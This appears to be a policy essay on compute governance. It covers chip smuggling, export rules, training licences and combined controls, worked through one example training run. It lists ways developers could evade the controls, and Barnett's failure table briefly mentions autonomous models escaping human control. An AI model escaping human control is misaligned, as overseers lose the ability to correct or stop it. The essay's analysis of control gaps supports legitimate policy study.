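The definition of a site matters. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, which suits a map but would be a poor basis for a legal limit. The November rule adds together linked data centres, as The Vanguard USA notes, and training thresholds count total FLOP wherever the chips are. Both approaches cover a divided training run in principle, but someone still has to notice that its parts are connected. Software has recognised AI training from power use and network activity with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres,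 according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it does less well when a run is spread across providers.

Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since a large model needs a lot of memory, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers between sites. He concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the second measure.

### Whether leakage means the controls have failed

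Smuggling on this scale is good evidence that export controls do not exclude Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. The 660,000 smuggled ones raised that by more than half. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the extra chips are worth:

log(1.86 ÷ 1.2) ÷ log(3) ≈ 0.4 years

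Smuggling saved Chinese developers about five months of the delay that the controls were supposed to cause. The range is about two to nine months, depending on how many chips arrived.

Defenders of the controls can point out that 660,000 chips are a small fraction of what American companies own. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. At the lower figure, if smugglers diverted 3% of the American share, China's new supply would grow by 63% and the ratio would fall to about 12.5, still leaving the United States far ahead. Both sides can therefore cite accurate figures about the same smuggled chips, which are a large addition to China's stock but a small share of America's.

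Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can also sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a fixed budget buys between half and two-thirds as many. This supports the view that the controls partly work, but it is little help in judging their effect on companies that could rent the same chips legally in Malaysia.

The best way to separate the two readings would be to compare what Chinese and American developers pay for an hour on a leading chip, using the cheapest route available to the Chinese developer. If the controls had failed, competition among smugglers and foreign firms that rent out chips would have pushed the two prices close together. A large and lasting gap would mean that chips were still scarce in China. Researchers would have to allow for Chinese subsidies, and they would need rental data that few providers publish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues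 that the US government needs some kind of customer checks even to know how China is using computing power. The November rule and Malaysia's disclosure law could supply part of that information in 2027.

A government that wants to prevent every unlicensed training run of 10^26 FLOP would need to know the largest number of untracked chips that a single developer could gather, not just their price. Ten thousand H100s can complete such a run in about 290 days, and the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 29 times that many.

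## One training run followed through all three controls

How easily a developer can escape a control depends on who it is and whose chips it uses. The differences are clearest if the training run stays the same and only the developer changes. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

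Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $700 million. The chips would draw about 125 megawatts, excluding cooling. The run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its third day and 10^26 after 29 days.

Suppose somebody orders the chips a year before training starts, a developer who rents them signs the contract six months before, and the developer applies for a training licence three months before. Real lead times vary, and the licence is hypothetical, modelled on the one ControlAI proposes.

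### An American firm that rents its chips

The cloud provider orders the chips, perhaps before it has a customer for them. Nvidia learns that the provider wants 100,000 processors but not who will use them. The chips stay in the United States, so the sale doesn't need an export licence from BIS. Nvidia could refuse the order, but the provider could buy from AMD or use chips of its own design.

Six months before the training run starts, the provider learns the developer's name, the number of chips and the length of the contract. It can refuse the business, but no law requires it to check or report this customer. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would add little here because the customer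 is American. If the provider refuses, the developer can try the few others with 100,000 chips to spare.

If the developer plans to sell its model in Europe, the European Commission may be the first regulator to hear of the run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which the developer knows by the time it signs the contract. The Commission cannot stop the run from starting.

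A licensing authority would learn the planned size of the run, the security measures and the proposed tests three months ahead. It could refuse a licence, and the provider could enforce the refusal by withholding the chips. The provider's bills would also expose a false declaration, because the developer would have to claim an implausible utilisation of less than 8% to bring the declared total below 10^26 FLOP. Cheating would be harder to detect if the developer rented about 17,000 chips from each of six providers. Each provider would then see less than 10^26 FLOP, and only a comparison of their records would reveal the whole run.

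### An American firm with its own data centre

A developer that owns its data centre orders the chips in its own name, so Nvidia knows a year ahead which developer will have them. Local officials and the electricity supplier probably know about the project even earlier, because the site needs permits and a large power connection. Analysts could also find the site in satellite images. They all learn that the firm is building a huge data centre, but not what it will train there. A council can reject the building on planning grounds, but it has no power over the model.

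When no outside provider can ask questions or close an account, control depends almost entirely on the licence. The authority would receive the same application as before but would have no provider's bills to check it against. From chip sales, it could calculate that 100,000 H100s perform at most 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in 146 days, but not how much of that computation went into one model.

A developer that is refused a licence still has the chips, the building and the electricity. If it starts training anyway, officials need a court order or the police to stop it. If they find out on the first day, they have 29 days before the training run passes 10^26 FLOP.

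### A Chinese firm that rents in Malaysia

The Malaysian operator of the data centre orders the chips, and under the November 2026 rule it needs American permission for two reasons. First, Malaysia is one of the five countries for which most shipments need a licence. Second, the tenant is headquartered in China, and 100,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion, roughly 132 times the limit for such tenants. BIS would therefore learn of the plan about a year before training and could refuse permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS can also require a licence just by telling a company that particular items present an unacceptable risk.

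Nvidia might refuse before BIS does, because it has told buyers it will not supply companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. An operator with 250,000 chips could rent 100,000 of them to a Chinese developer and stay under that limit, though it would need a licence from BIS. Nvidia's refusals may also matter less in future. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia now has 39% of leading AI developers' agreements for future computing, less than half its share in 2023–25.

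If the chips are already in the data centre, its operator has the most direct control over who uses them. The operator learns who the tenant is when they negotiate the contract, and it can refuse access or cut it off later. The tenant could hide behind a front company. It could also split the run among unrelated operators, but it would need 133 of them to stay within the limit at each, and BIS would probably treat their sites as linked. Moving to another region no longer helps much, because the limit applies to foreign data centres everywhere. The US government has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and according to NDTV Profit, the company reportedly also sought access through Europe. The rule would not cover a data centre in the United States.

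No authority would license the training run itself. An American licence would not normally bind a Chinese company in Malaysia, Malaysia has no such law, and China's filing rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. If the front company deceives both the exporter and the operator, nobody else can refuse to allow the run.

The result also depends on the tenant's nationality. If a French firm rented the same chips, the operator would still need a licence to bring them into Malaysia, but the limit on Chinese tenants would not apply. If the French firm rented them in Norway instead, neither the licence requirement nor the limit would apply.

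### The three versions compared

The table rates each version by how well all the controls together would work, including the hypothetical licence for the two American firms.

| Property | American firm, rented chips | American firm, own data centre | Chinese firm renting in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | High: few providers have 100,000 chips to rent | High: few developers can pay for the site | High for chip suppliers, medium for operators |
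| Excludability | High: the provider can withhold the chips | Low once the chips arrive: officials need a court or the police | High before delivery, medium afterwards |
| Quantifiability | High: bills confirm chips and hours | Medium: sales reveal the chips but not their use | Medium: BIS can count chips but depends on the operator for hours |
| Detectability | High if the provider must report, otherwise low | High for the building, low for the run | High for the building, medium for the tenant |

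The developer with its own data centre is the hardest of the three to stop, although it is probably the easiest to find. No version allows a refusal on the government's behalf at all three points. The provider and the licensing authority could each refuse the American tenant, but only the authority could refuse the American owner. BIS and the operator could each refuse the Chinese tenant.

### What a second and a third control add

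Suppose that each control catches 80% of the attempts to train a dangerous model without permission. This figure and those that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the controls miss cases independently of one another, all three together catch:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 99.2%

The second control raises the share of cases caught from 80% to 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%. If all three cost the same to run, each extra case caught costs five times as much with the second control as with the first, and 25 times as much with the third.

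It is generous to assume that the controls fail independently. If each control misses 20% of cases, and 15 of those 20 percentage points are cases that all three miss, the three together catch at most 85%. The second control can add at most five points to the first control's 80%, and if it adds all five, the third adds nothing.

Several kinds of case do escape all three controls:

- **Smuggled chips at a hidden site.** The seller's records end with an intermediary, there is no provider with an account to close, and the developer does not apply for a licence.
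- **Models below every limit.** All three controls measure compute, so rising algorithmic efficiency weakens them together.
- **Downloaded models.** A developer that refines a published model may need too little compute for any of the controls to apply.
- **False ownership.** The November rule makes the exporter rely on the data centre's customer checks. A front company that fools one has usually fooled the other.

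Other cases escape one control but not another, and a second control is worth most there because it applies to people or facts that the first one misses. A provider's bills can expose a developer that misreports its utilisation to the licensing authority. Customer checks can catch a forbidden tenant in a data centre that bought its chips lawfully from an exporter. A licence covers a developer that has no outside provider.

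*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects the idea that each measure is useful by itself. It compares technical limits on chips, systems for tracing them and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if one is missing. If the system needs all three measures, and each works independently with a probability of 80%, the system works only 51% of the time.

The right calculation depends on the developer. One refusal stops a company that applies honestly and obeys the decision. To stop a company that never applies, an authority must find the chips, connect them to the developer and have the legal power to act. If any of these steps fails, the run can go ahead.

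### Three proposals that join the controls

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the US Senate. It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The bill would have placed duties at all three points:

- Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, its beneficial owners and where it would use the product, and to report customers who might threaten national security.
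- Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report their location and owner.
- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to secure them and test them for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. A new office in the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to review a model before release and could have banned the release.

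Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The example run shows gaps in the bill. At 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s perform 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold for reporting a data centre. At 8-bit precision they are well above it, and the bill did not specify which precision to use. The identity checks would not have applied to the American tenant because they covered only foreign customers. A seller supplying the Malaysian operator would have had to identify the operator's owners, but the bill's minimum list did not mention the operator's tenants. Because the office's power to refuse began at release, S. 5616 would not have stopped the training run in any of the three versions.

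Belfield would link the controls by offering chips in return for accepting regulation. At home, developers would initially submit risk assessments before large training runs, and later they would need approval for the runs. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how data centres were using their chips. They might also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a late answer could mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared run. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate enough chips for frontier training.

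An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Malaysia would therefore need its own system for reviewing training runs before the operator could order 100,000 H100s, and this system would fill the gap at the training stage. A country that can make its own chips, as China increasingly can, would have less incentive to seek certification. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that they would make much less sense if algorithms became far more efficient or developers could easily train across scattered sites.

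The strictest proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An executive council, initially of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. They would also restrict research into better algorithms.

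The example run would break the ban after seven hours. The 16-chip limit is meant to make the ban enforceable, and at 40% utilisation 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so some runs that legally needed approval could still go undetected. The ban would also prohibit training models that are already ordinary. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

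They admit that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and say they chose low limits for that reason. They also admit that their agreement would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. A reader who thinks that unlikely has little reason to prefer their regime to Belfield's.

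### Which failures a government could undo

If a control fails, the failure may be repairable or permanent. Barnett, also at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is.

| Barnett's judgement | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |
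| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; training spreads across small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics makes agreement harder |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods or heavy inference bypass training limits; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; autonomous models escape human control |

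These are one researcher's judgements, made with a regime like MIRI's in mind, but the reasoning about finished models applies more widely. During training, a developer keeps many copies of the parameters on different chips and saves more at intervals. It could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to another government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The three possible mistakes in the example run therefore differ greatly in how easily they can be corrected. If a provider accepts the wrong tenant, it can close the account. If BIS approves the wrong shipment, the chips will keep working for years, but officials may still be able to find them. If an authority licenses a run that produces a dangerous model, withdrawing the licence afterwards may achieve very little.

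Some failures also cause or worsen others. In Barnett's table, eight of the other 14 failures can directly lead to somebody training a dangerous model, and untracked chips make distributed training and rising efficiency more harmful. This is another reason to doubt that the three controls would miss cases independently.

He advises governments to begin with measures that are cheap now and hard to introduce later, such as tracking chips and keeping their production in few places. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud providers. Most chips would then sit in a small number of large data centres, which would make all three controls easier to run. It would also make more companies depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with some of their cloud customers.

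### The power to decide who may build AI

The three controls are meant to give greater power over who may train a large model, and that is also the main drawback of combining them. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and that governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent and entrench inequality. Technical controls add further risks, because an attacker who gains access to a remote off-switch can use it.

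Each additional gatekeeper can also make mistakes. If three gatekeepers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless applicants, independently of one another, about 14% of harmless projects will be refused at least once. Putting all three decisions in one office would reduce conflicting answers, but one official could then block a developer at every stage. S. 5616 would have moved partly towards this by placing its review office in the Commerce Department, which already runs the export controls through BIS. Under American law, the department can approve or block advanced chip exports without consulting Congress, as The Standard reports in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules.

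Another way to divide the power is through the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent any one party from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also let each of them veto a harmless one. Sastry and colleagues consider the idea speculative and suited only to extreme situations.

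Their more practical safeguards limit what an authority may control and how it decides. They would exempt consumer hardware and small clusters, which would keep nearly all computing outside the controls. They estimate that in 2022 fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres. The authority would use advance controls only for harms too large to compensate, collect as little private information as possible, and review the thresholds at least once a year. They would also have the law limit which companies the authority can regulate and what it can ask them, and provide for public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, published reports and appeals to a court.

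Current rules and proposals meet these standards unevenly. S. 5616 limited its tests to a few grave risks and required the office to explain each ban, but appeals ended with the Secretary of Commerce, and the bill called for a review of the threshold only every two years. The November rule took effect on the day of publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover university laboratories and small companies, which Sastry and colleagues want to leave alone. MIRI could not simply raise the limit to spare them, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach its 10^24 threshold for banned training in about a month.
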